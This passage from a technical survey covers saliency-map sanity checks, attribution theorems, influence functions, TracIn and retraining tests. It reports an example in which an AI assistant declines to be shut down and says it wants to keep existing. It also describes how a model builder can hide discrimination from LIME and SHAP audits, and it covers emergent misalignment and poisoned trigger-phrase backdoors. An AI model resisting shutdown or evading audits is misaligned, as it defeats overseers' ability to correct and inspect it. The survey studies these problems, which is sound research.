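The two sets of results are compatible. Guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, so the original test does not show that the method ignores the weights in general. But on an ordinary photograph of one centred object, its map looks much the same with or without learning, and a user has no way to tell whether the map reflects what the network learned. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that once both methods pass, the test gives no reason to prefer either.

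Researchers also use metrics to score the maps. Many metrics remove pixels in order of saliency and measure how fast the class score falls. Another removes pixels one at a time and correlates each pixel's saliency Rᵢ with the resulting drop Δᵢ in the class score. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used statistics from psychological testing to examine whether such metrics are reliable. A reliable metric should rank the saliency methods similarly from one image to the next.

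The metrics they examined could fail this test. Scores varied widely between images and depended on details that papers often leave unexplained, such as whether a removed pixel is replaced with the dataset's average colour or a random one. Different metrics also did not appear to measure the same thing. The experiments used a single network and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so it is uncertain how far the problem extends to other networks and images, but researchers who publish rankings of saliency methods need to rule it out.

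Removing pixels to test a saliency map produces a picture unlike any in the training data. The class score may fall because the picture is strange, even if the missing pixels were unimportant. ROAR addresses this by removing the most salient pixels from every training image and training a new network on the altered images. If accuracy falls far more than after random removal, the saliency method probably found informative pixels. But the new network may rely on cues that the original didn't use, and ROAR can't show whether the map for a particular image is right.

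### Different maps for the same prediction

A map can also change when neither the network nor its prediction does. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for a change δ to an image that solves

maximise D(map(x), map(x + δ)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel and the same predicted label

Here D measures how different two maps are, and ε is small enough that people can't see the change. One version of the search reduced the saliency of the most salient pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third increased saliency in a region chosen in advance. The searches could make maps from plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related method, highlight parts of the picture a person would consider irrelevant. Similar changes disrupted influence functions, which score training examples instead of pixels.

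A small function shows how this can happen. Let f(x₁, x₂) be the larger of its two inputs. At (1.00, 0.99) the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.00) the output is still 1, but the gradient is (0, 1). Integrated gradients from (0, 0) also gives all the credit to x₁ at the first point and all of it to x₂ at the second. Networks built from ReLUs have the same geometry, with many more pieces. According to Sarpong and Commey, Dombrowski and colleagues argued in 2019 that the prediction is made of flat pieces joined at their edges, so the gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at each border.

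Every map in this example gives the slopes correctly, but the manipulation shows that the map for one image may not hold for another that looks identical. This matters a great deal to a doctor deciding where to take a biopsy. An attacker could also exploit this weakness, since nothing about the prediction would look wrong.

In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019), adversarial training on handwritten digits made gradient maps considerably more robust and had little effect on accuracy. But this training produces a different network, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain one already in use.

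The person who builds the model can deceive users more directly. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that explain a model by feeding it altered inputs. These inputs often look unlike real data, so a builder can make a model that discriminates against people in real cases but behaves fairly on inputs that look altered. The resulting explanation then hides the discrimination.

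### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Integrated gradients and SHAP have a reputation for reliability because they satisfy mathematical axioms. For each feature, SHAP averages the change in output when that feature is added to the baseline, over every order in which the features could be added. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that two of these axioms are a disadvantage in some of the most common uses of such scores.

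The first axiom is completeness. The scores φ₁, φ₂, ... must add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(baseline)]

The second is linearity, in a special sense. If the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ..., then feature j must get the same score as it would from fⱼ alone.

Suppose a user wants to know whether slightly raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Three functions of a single input z show the difficulty. Each equals 0 at the baseline z = 0 and 1 at z = 2.

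| Function | Score at z = 2 from any complete method | Slope at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| z/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 − max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 0 |
| 2z up to z = 1, then 3 − z | 1 | −1 |

The score is 1 whether the output is rising, flat or falling. This follows from completeness, which ties the score to the two ends of the path, while the user's question concerns only one of them. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, since in a sum of one-feature functions, swapping a rising fⱼ for a falling one can leave every score unchanged.

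A rule that answers "falling" with probability p whenever the score is 1 is right with probability p about the third function and 1 − p about the first. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the score and guessed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, no rule based on a complete and linear method can guarantee a higher total for any pair of behaviours the user wants to distinguish. First, the feature must vary continuously around x, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to join any behaviour near x to a suitable piecewise linear function further away, as ReLU networks of reasonable size are.

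Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials that took scores near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the measured outcome. A score of zero does not necessarily mean that a feature has no effect, nor does a positive score necessarily mean that increasing the feature increases the output.

Most of these methods still describe linear models correctly. The plain gradient is reliable for infinitesimally small changes, where complete and linear methods can fail because they depend on a distant baseline. Knowledge about the data or how the model learned might also rule out the functions on which the methods fail. The theorem concerns guarantees over all models in a class, so it doesn't show that the scores mislead in every actual network. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for a family of polynomials and in experiments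 on eight datasets.

They advise querying the model directly. To learn whether a higher credit score would change a decision, a bank can raise the score in the input and run the model again, repeating this to test a range of values.

The theorem limits what users can infer from one large family of attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey summarise it too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

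### Unstated choices

Disagreement is common all the same. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such failures usually go back to choices that users never see, and they connect the two as follows:

| Choice | What can go wrong | Methods affected |
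|---|---|---|
| What stands in for a removed feature | The model has to respond to inputs unlike any it was trained on | Occlusion, SHAP, LIME |
| The baseline | Scores change with it, sometimes in sign | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Taking the slope at one point or along a path | Saturated features score close to zero | Gradient, integrated gradients with few steps |
| A modified rule for the backward pass | The map may survive randomised weights | Guided backpropagation |
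| How the method samples altered inputs | Scores vary from run to run | LIME, sampled versions of SHAP |

On this view, two methods may disagree because they measure different things, as in the saturation example, where the gradient is 0 and the integrated gradient is 1. A researcher can learn something about the model from a disagreement only if both methods use the same choices. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices, including the exact output that the scores explain and any processing of the map before display.

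The checklist would make many published maps easier to interpret, but it can't make a poorly chosen question useful. The evidence on the list also needs careful reading. The survey lists gradient times input and integrated gradients as passing both randomisation tests, whereas Adebayo and colleagues found that only the signs of the attributions changed clearly and the maps still looked much the same.

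### Attention weights and language models

Language models compute attention weights that resemble a saliency map. At each position in the text, an attention layer assigns weights to the positions it can draw on and mixes information from them in those proportions. A weight shows how much is taken from a position, but it doesn't show what the information is or whether later layers use it, so a weight of 0.6 on the word "terrible" doesn't mean that the word is 60% of the reason for a negative verdict. Sarpong and Commey recount that critics showed quite different weights can produce nearly the same prediction, so the weights don't identify a unique explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that an explanation can be plausible without being the only one, and proposed ways to test whether a given attention pattern is plausible. The reply is fair, but a plausible pattern is still only a hypothesis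 about what the output depends on. Attention rollout follows the mixing further by multiplying the weights through successive layers, but it still leaves out what the other parts of the network do with the result.

Gradients are difficult to apply to text. Unlike a pixel's brightness, a word can't change by a small amount, so researchers take the gradient with respect to the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. A small step from that embedding usually produces numbers that don't correspond to any word. A chatbot's answer also consists of many tokens, each with its own score to explain, and the same prompt can lead to different answers when the model samples its words at random. Sarpong and Commey therefore describe attribution for large language models as largely an open problem, in which it is unsettled even whether to score tokens, phrases or whole documents.

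Bastings and colleagues tested saliency methods on text classifiers by planting a shortcut, much as Yona and Greenfeld did with images. They added a word or pattern to the training data that gives away the label, confirmed that the trained classifier used it, and then checked whether a saliency method ranked it near the top. This compares the map with something the model is known to use, whereas words that people mark as important may not be the ones the model relied on. A method that finds a planted word may still miss a subtler cue that depends on several words together.

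### A slope at one input

Even an exact gradient describes the function only at a single input. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the slope with respect to x₁ equals x₂, so it is 1 at the point (1, 1) and −1 at (1, −1). A researcher who saw only the saliency map for (1, 1) might conclude that raising x₁ always raises the output, but it lowers the output when x₂ is negative. Averaging over many inputs would not help if the positive and negative values of x₂ cancelled out, because the average slope would be zero even though x₁ affects the output whenever x₂ is not zero.

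Nor can a gradient with respect to the input reveal the mechanism. One network might multiply x₁ by x₂ directly, while another computes

[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²] / 4

The two expressions are equal for all inputs, so the networks have identical input gradients, and integrated gradients from the same baseline gives them identical scores. Specialists call this property implementation invariance and consider it a virtue, because an explanation of what a function does should not depend on how the function is written. But it also means that the map does not show how the network computes its output. Gradients with respect to the internal units would distinguish the two networks, but each would still predict only the effect of a small change to one unit, so a researcher has to make a larger change to learn its effect.

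## Estimating which training examples shaped an output

Saliency maps treat a network's weights as fixed. Training-data attribution is concerned with how the weights came about, and in particular with how much each training example contributed to a given output. It usually starts from a counterfactual, which is how the output would differ if the example had been absent from training. Researchers can measure this directly by removing the example, training again and comparing the outputs. Doing so for every example in a dataset of a million would take a million training runs, so they try to estimate the difference from the one network they have.

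### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from 1970s statistics. They calculate how the trained network would respond to a tiny change in an example's share of the training loss, instead of removing the example.

Let θ be the list of all the network's weights and L(z, θ) the loss on an example z. Training on n examples looks for the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss

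R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

If we add a small extra amount ε of the loss on one example z, the new best weights, θ̂_ε, minimise R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

1. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so ∇R(θ̂_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂_ε) = 0.
2. Because ε is small, θ̂_ε lies close to θ̂. Call the difference Δ and approximate each gradient near θ̂ by a straight line: ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂)Δ ≈ 0.
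3. The first term is zero, since θ̂ was the original minimum. The last multiplies two small quantities, so drop it.
4. Solve for the change in the weights: Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

H is the Hessian of R, a square table with one row and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which the slope for one weight changes as another weight moves, so the table describes how the loss curves around θ̂.

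Removing z altogether corresponds to ε = −1/n. Multiplying the resulting change in the weights by the slope of the loss on a test example gives the estimated effect of the removal:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

If the result is positive, the loss would rise without z, so z helped.

At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Removing one example upsets this balance, and H⁻¹ converts the imbalance into a change in the weights. The weights move further in directions where the loss is nearly flat than where it curves steeply, because it takes a larger movement there to restore the balance.

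### Four numbers and their mean

We can check the formula by hand on a model with one weight, θ, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean of the numbers, 4. The gradient of the loss on x is θ − x, and H is 1.

For x = 10 the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 changes θ by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. The mean of the remaining values, 1, 2 and 3, is 2, so θ actually changes by −2.

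If the test point is 3 instead, its loss is ½(4 − 3)² = 0.5 and its gradient is 1, so the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 1.5 to −1, which is impossible for a squared loss. The loss actually doesn't change, because 2 is as far from 3 as 4 is.

The prediction has two errors. First, H still includes the curvature of the removed example. The three remaining examples supply only ¾ of H, so the predicted move of −1.5 should be divided by ¾, which gives the correct move of −2. Second, as θ decreases from 4, the test loss falls until θ reaches 3 and then rises, but the formula assumes the slope stays the same as at θ = 4.

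| Number removed | New mean | Predicted change in loss at 3 | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +0.75 | +1.50 |
| 2 | 4.67 | +0.50 | +0.89 |
| 3 | 4.33 | +0.25 | +0.39 |
| 10 | 2 | −1.50 | 0 |

The formula puts the first three in the right order but gives the largest score to the one number whose removal does not change the test loss.

Such errors shrink when each example is a small part of the data. Suppose the training set holds 250 copies of each number. The mean is still 4, and removing a single 10 moves it by −0.00601, against a prediction of −0.006. The predicted and real falls in the test loss also agree to within about 0.2%. But adding up the predictions for all 250 tens still gives −1.5, while removing them all would still move the mean by −2. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that removing a group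 can change the best weights a great deal, which makes a linear approximation less accurate. Adding second-order terms to the formula improved their estimates for groups in linear models.

### The trouble with the Hessian

A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and inverting it directly would take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. Koh and Liang instead approximate H⁻¹∇L(z_test) by repeatedly multiplying individual examples' Hessians by vectors, without writing out the matrices. Each multiplication takes about as long as computing one gradient. They do this approximation once for each test example, and scoring a training example then takes only its own gradient and a dot product.

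A harder problem is that H may have no inverse. This happens in the two-unit network from the first section when its output, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, is trained to equal X. Since u₁ and u₂ are always equal, only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the loss. The loss is therefore flat as the weights (w₁, w₂) move along the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and H has no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to each diagonal entry of H, as if the loss curved upwards slightly more in every direction.

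With damping, the formula can be computed for this network, but it gives every training example an influence of zero. This is because the network fits every example perfectly, so every training gradient is zero. The result is correct in that removing any one example from a large training set would make no difference, but it doesn't explain why training tied the output to u₁ and not to u₂.

On a simpler model, influence scores pointed to a problem that the weights did not reveal. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a type of model that suits the theory, to predict which of about 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. Before training, they removed 20 of the 24 children from the data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these, picked at random, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential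 as the next most influential patient. Inspecting the weights would not have revealed the problem, because 14 of the 127 input features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child.

### Adding up a training run

TracIn avoids the Hessian by asking a different question. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed adding up how much the loss on a test example fell each time training used the example z. If θ_t are the weights before step t, the ideal score is

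Σ [L(z_test, θ_t) − L(z_test, θ_t₊₁)], over the steps t that used z

The scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the test loss during training, much as the pixel scores of integrated gradients add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline.

This version assumes that the network trains on one example at a time, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic because it would be far too slow. It also requires the researcher to choose the test example before training starts. The practical version uses gradients. A training step of size η on z changes the weights by −η∇L(z, θ), so the test loss falls by roughly η times the dot product of the two gradients. Instead of replaying every step, the method calculates this product at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the weights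 that engineers saved during training:

TracIn(z, z_test) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(z, θₖ) · ∇L(z_test, θₖ)

The example with four numbers shows how TracIn differs from an influence function. Suppose training starts at θ = 0 with η = 0.1, and the first step uses the 10. This step moves θ to 1, and the loss at 3 falls from 4.5 to 2. Much later, at θ = 4, another step on the 10 moves θ to 4.6, and the loss at 3 rises from 0.5 to 1.28. TracIn adds the early benefit and the later harm together, while the influence function, calculated at θ = 4, measures only the harm.

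Garima and colleagues argue that their question is better when a dataset contains many near-copies. Deleting one copy would probably have no effect, even if the copies together shaped the output. TracIn credits each copy for the steps that used it. But its scores describe a particular training run and don't show whether other examples would have taught the network the same thing.

To compare the methods, the researchers gave wrong labels to 10% of the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They then ranked the pictures by each one's influence on its own loss, using only the network's last layer for both methods. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, compared with fewer than half for influence functions. But a picture's TracIn score on itself is a sum of squared gradient lengths, which is large for any picture the network fits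 badly. The result is therefore good evidence that TracIn finds outliers, but much weaker evidence that it can explain an ordinary output.

Large gradients can also distort the explanations. Examples that the network misclassified were rated as strong influences on many different test examples, so Garima and colleagues omitted them from the lists they showed. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method can overestimate the influence of such outliers. The results depend on the choice of checkpoints too. In the CIFAR-10 test, an early checkpoint found more mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one found more mislabelled trucks, presumably because the network learned different classes at different times. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

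### Retrieval by resemblance

The approach that takes the least compute uses no gradients for the training examples. It stores a list of activations, or another numerical summary, for each training passage and retrieves the passages whose lists are most similar to the output's. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does this because the inverse Hessian is infeasible to compute for models of its size. A small extra network translates the model's activations into the space used to index the training passages. The paper describes the result as a "scalable proxy for influence", not as a causal account.

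In the table of four numbers, the 3 is the training example most like the test point, yet removing it raises the test loss less than removing the 1 or the 2. Koh and Liang found something similar in a model that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. The model treated some training sevens as so different from the test seven that including them made it less likely to classify the test image as a seven. A score based on overlapping pixels would count every training seven as helpful, because pixel brightness is never negative.

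Influence also depends on how poorly the model fits a training example and how much the other examples limit changes to the model. A similarity score doesn't measure either of these, and a passage could score highly even if the model had never trained on it. Retrieval is therefore a reasonable way to find possible sources, but showing that one of them shaped the output requires other evidence.

### Influence in models of up to 52 billion weights

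Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a network with more than 300 million weights. In a project led from Anthropic, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights, as reported in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. The largest model's full Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries.

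The researchers first changed the quantity to estimate, because large models have many equally good sets of weights and engineers usually stop training before it reaches any of them. They asked which nearby weights would fit an added sequence better while keeping the model's outputs and weights close to their current values. The answer has the same form as before, except that H is replaced by a related matrix that always has an inverse once damping is added.

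To invert that matrix, they used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds the layer's matrix from two much smaller ones. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices with a million entries each replace one with a trillion. EK-FAC then corrects the scale along each direction that the small matrices define.

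The remaining problem was computing the training gradients. Doing this for the whole training corpus would take as much computation as training the model again, and a naive search would have to repeat it for every output. In some experiments the researchers considered only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the output, though this could miss influences that don't depend on shared words. In others they compressed the gradients of many outputs so that they all fitted in memory, then compared each of at least 10 million unfiltered sequences with all the outputs at once. This still covered only a fraction of the corpus.

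"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" reports as its main finding that the most influential training sequences had a more abstract connection to the output as models grew. In one example, an AI assistant declines to consent to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the top sequences included passages about Anglican bishops in the American colonies and a coalition crisis in Israel, which shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer. For the largest model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which the ship's computer Hal asks the crew to stay, and another influential sequence described a man close to death in a desert.

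A word problem about a girl who sells hair clips to her friends showed the same pattern. One influential sequence for the smallest model came from a court case about the clips that secure a lift, while one of the top sequences for the largest model contained a calculation of an average number of friends. The researchers also translated two of the prompts and answers into Korean and Turkish. The top ten English sequences had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, and progressively more in the larger ones. Simple facts were an exception, since even in the smallest model, passages that contained the answer influenced the response to a question about how people measure inflation.

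No single sequence had much influence. Influence here measures how much the logarithm of the answer's probability would rise if training included one more copy of the sequence, so a value of 1 would multiply the probability by about 2.7. The researchers plotted scores for eight outputs of the largest model. No sequence scored above 1 for any of them, and scores above 0.1, which would raise the probability by about 10%, were rare. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence. The Hal passage may be the most influential one the search found, but the model's answer did not come from that passage alone.

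Surprisingly, a training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. If the prompt asks who the first president was, a passage that names Washington before mentioning the office should therefore have almost no influence.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that the models' role-playing comes from imitating similar behaviour in the training text, not from sophisticated planning. The lists fit that conclusion but are a weak test of it, because the answers came from a larger assistant with additional training, while the scores describe smaller models that had only learned to predict text. The scores therefore help explain how such an answer became possible, but not why the assistant gave it. The calculation also left out the attention layers, and because it stays close to the final weights, the researchers expect it to miss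 events such as the formation of a complex circuit during training.

The way the researchers selected sequences is another reason for caution. Sequences whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens often looked irrelevant, so the researchers usually excluded them from the examples they presented. They say it is unclear whether such sequences reflect an error in the method or a real influence. If the influence is real, the published examples make the models' generalisation look more sensible than it is. This problem affects the comparison between model sizes less, because the researchers used the same rule for every model.

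They tested EK-FAC against their redefined target because retraining would have taken too much computation. It did about as well as a much slower standard method and better than plain gradient products, whose top-ranked training sequences had no noticeable connection to the output. However, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings tested, partly because a change in a model's weights need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

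### Attribution to a concept

An influence function explains one output, including its incidental words. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a model that answers a question about revenge with violent advice and also mentions identity checks and privacy. They grouped the influential training examples by the SAE features active in them. With ordinary influence functions, the top features concerned subjects such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

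Their alternative is to choose a direction v in a layer's activations, such as a probe or an SAE feature, and attribute the activation along it. If a(x, θ) are the layer's activations on a test input x, the activation of the concept is f_v = v · a(x, θ), and its gradient replaces the gradient of the test loss:

score(z) = ∇f_v(x) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

With v set to a direction for an "evil" persona, the top features for the same answer about revenge now concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality.

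The calculation is as slow as before, so the paper derives two shortcuts. It replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, then does the same with the terms that link activations to weights. This reduces the calculation to comparing v with the activations on the training example.

| Method | What it compares | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Test-loss gradient and training gradient, through H⁻¹ | 1,161 s |
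| Concept Influence | Gradient of the concept's activation and training gradient, through H⁻¹ | 1,170 s |
| Projection difference | v and the difference between activations on the training answer and on the model's own answer | 142 s |
| Vector filter | v and the activations on the training answer | 57 s |

The speed-up of more than 20 times comes from the vector filter, not Concept Influence. These times exclude preparing the inverse Hessian, which only the first two methods need. The vector filter is essentially a probe run over the training data. It can find examples that express the concept, but it doesn't estimate what would happen if they were removed.

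Kowal and colleagues tested all four methods on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on flawed data from a narrow area, such as bad medical advice, begins to behave badly in other areas. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had a language model rate how "evil" its answers were. The ratings fell substantially. Training on only the most influential 10 to 20% of examples could produce a worse model than training on all of them. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

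The shortcuts worked well when the flawed data resembled the behaviour in question, as with bad medical advice, but much worse when it did not. On a set of maths problems with faulty solutions, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples, and projection difference also became less reliable. This is to be expected of methods based on resemblance, since a wrong sum does not look much like malice. The slower gradient methods remained more reliable on these problems.

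The vector filter worked better on ordinary data. The researchers trained a small Qwen2 model on public conversations, about 2 to 3% of them toxic. Training on all of them raised the instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised the "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same score of 67 with an "evil" rating of 0.8. The filter takes less compute and may be good enough for cleaning a dataset, even though a high filter score is not evidence that a particular example caused the behaviour.

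### Nudging the model on its own text

Because H is symmetric, exchanging the training example and the test example leaves the dot product in the influence formula unchanged. To a first approximation, training on the output therefore affects the loss on a training example as much as training on that example affects the loss on the output. A researcher can train briefly on the output and see which training examples' losses change, instead of testing every training example's effect on the output.

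Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, do this in both directions. They take a text that the model has generated and make two altered copies of the model. Ten small training steps make the text more likely in one copy, and ten steps in the opposite direction make it less likely in the other. They scale each step by a rough estimate of how sensitive the model is to each weight, to limit damage to the rest of what it has learned. If ℓ(z, θ₋) and ℓ(z, θ₊) are the losses of the two copies on a training passage z, its score is

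|ℓ(z, θ₋) − ℓ(z, θ₊)|

In the example with four numbers, nudging θ towards the test point 3 might give 3.9, and nudging it away might give 4.1. The loss differs between these two values by 0.6 for the training number 1, 0.4 for 2, 0.2 for 3 and 1.2 for 10. These differences are exactly 0.8 times the absolute values of the influence predictions in the table. The method therefore wrongly ranks the 10 first, as the influence predictions do. Because it keeps only the size of the change, it also cannot distinguish examples that made the text more likely from examples that made it less likely.

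Berdoz and colleagues trained two small models similar to GPT-2, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on books from Project Gutenberg. To compare attribution methods, they took each method's top passages, trained the model on them for one step and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. On Wikipedia, their method did best except when they used only the top passage, where a simple keyword search did best. On the books, it did better than a search by text similarity when they used 10 or more passages, but often did worse with fewer. This measure suits their method because both rely on small steps from the finished model and ignore the direction of the change.

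Retraining is a more independent check, and the researchers did it for four generated texts. They removed each method's top 20, 50 or 100 passages from the books and trained new models from scratch. Removing the passages chosen by their own method raised the loss on the texts most. Four texts and a training set of 2 million tokens are a small basis for conclusions about large models. The method would also be hard to scale, because every new text requires two passes over the entire training corpus. The researchers also highlight the individual words whose loss changed most, but say they have not established that those words had a causal role.

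## Retraining experiments that test data attribution

Retraining on altered data is the reference test for attribution scores because it directly measures what they are meant to predict. It includes effects that a gradient at the end of training leaves out, such as other examples taking over the role of a deleted one. However, retraining provides surprisingly little information about the effect of a single example.

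### Noise between training runs

Two training runs on the same data produce different networks, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Suppose that the loss on a test picture varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that deleting one training picture raises it by 0.001 on average. If a researcher trains m networks with the picture and m without it, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

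0.1 × √(2/m)

For the effect to be twice its standard error, m must be 80,000 runs. Repeating this for each of 50,000 training pictures would take about four billion runs.

Training each network on a random half of the data is far more efficient. Each picture is then in the training sets of about half of the networks, so the same networks provide a comparison for every picture. With 300,000 networks, the standard error in this example falls to about 0.00037 for all 50,000 pictures. This figure excludes the extra noise from differences in which other pictures each network was trained on, which a regression can largely remove.

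Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this with CIFAR-10. They trained 300,000 small image classifiers on random halves of the 50,000 training pictures. Each took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight of them could train the whole set in about a week. For each test picture, they recorded the margin, which is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. They then fitted a linear model, called a datamodel, that predicts the margin from the list of training pictures present:

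predicted margin = w₀ + Σ wⱼ, over the pictures j in the subset

The weight wⱼ estimates how much picture j raises the margin. The fit penalises the total size of the weights, so most pictures that make little difference get a weight of zero.

On new random halves of the training set, the predictions had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the real margins, after the researchers averaged the real margins over 100 networks per subset to reduce noise. The datamodels, which are simple sums, also predicted the effect of removing chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 pictures from the full training set, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But a datamodel describes the average network that a training procedure produces, and a particular network may differ from that average.

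### How the linear datamodeling score works

Few researchers can train 300,000 networks, but a smaller number is enough to test scores that come from another method. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) does this in five steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its loss on a test example.
3. Predict the loss for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples it leaves out.
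4. Rank the subsets by predicted loss and by real loss, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.
5. Average the result over many test examples.

The model from the previous section, which fits one weight to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, is small enough to retrain on every pair of numbers. The influence formula predicted that removing 1, 2, 3 or 10 would change the loss at 3 by +0.75, +0.50, +0.25 or −1.50, respectively. Keeping only 1 and 2 means removing 3 and 10, so the predicted change is 0.25 − 1.50 = −1.25.

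| Numbers kept | Predicted change in loss | Real loss after retraining | Predicted rank | Real rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1.25 | 1.13 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.75 | 0.13 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 10 | +0.75 | 3.13 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 10 | +1.00 | 4.50 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 and 10 | +1.25 | 6.13 | 6 | 6 |

If d is the difference between a subset's two ranks and m is the number of subsets, the rank correlation is

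1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77

This is a good score, even though the formula was badly wrong about removing the 10 alone. The exact effects of removing each number alone (+1.50, +0.89, +0.39 and 0) get an LDS of only 0.60. Removing only the 10 moves the mean from one side of 3 to the other, so the exact effect understates how much the 10 matters in smaller sets. LDS therefore tests whether scores predict the effect of large changes to the data, and a high LDS does not guarantee that they are right about a single deletion.

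Noise also limits the score that any method can reach. If half of the variation in loss between retrained models came from their random seeds, even perfect predictions would correlate with the results at only about 0.71, the square root of a half. Researchers can raise this limit by training several models on each subset, so scores are hard to compare between studies that trained different numbers of models per subset.

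TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) makes predictions similar to those of datamodels but needs far fewer networks. It approximates each network by a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients, compresses the gradients by random projection, and averages the results over several networks trained on random subsets. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a variant of the influence function.

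### Tests of influence functions

In 2021 Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence estimates with the results of retraining in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Deng and colleagues note that the estimates also depended on network size and training settings.

Li and colleagues tested the methods on two language models with about 7 billion weights, Llama 2 and Mistral. They fine-tuned the models, meaning that they trained them further on a small dataset, using a technique that adjusts only a small set of added weights. There were three tasks:

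- finding the harmful examples behind a harmful answer
- matching a test example to training examples of the same class, such as the same emotion or the same kind of arithmetic
- finding the poisoned examples that had taught a model to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger phrase

For Llama 2, the table shows how often each method's top-ranked training example came from the expected group. LiSSA and DataInf approximate the inverse Hessian, the gradient product leaves it out, and the method in the last column ranks examples by how similar their activations are.

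| Task | Gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 50% of the set | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 8% of the set | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions, five classes | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Grammar, ten classes | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic, ten classes | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
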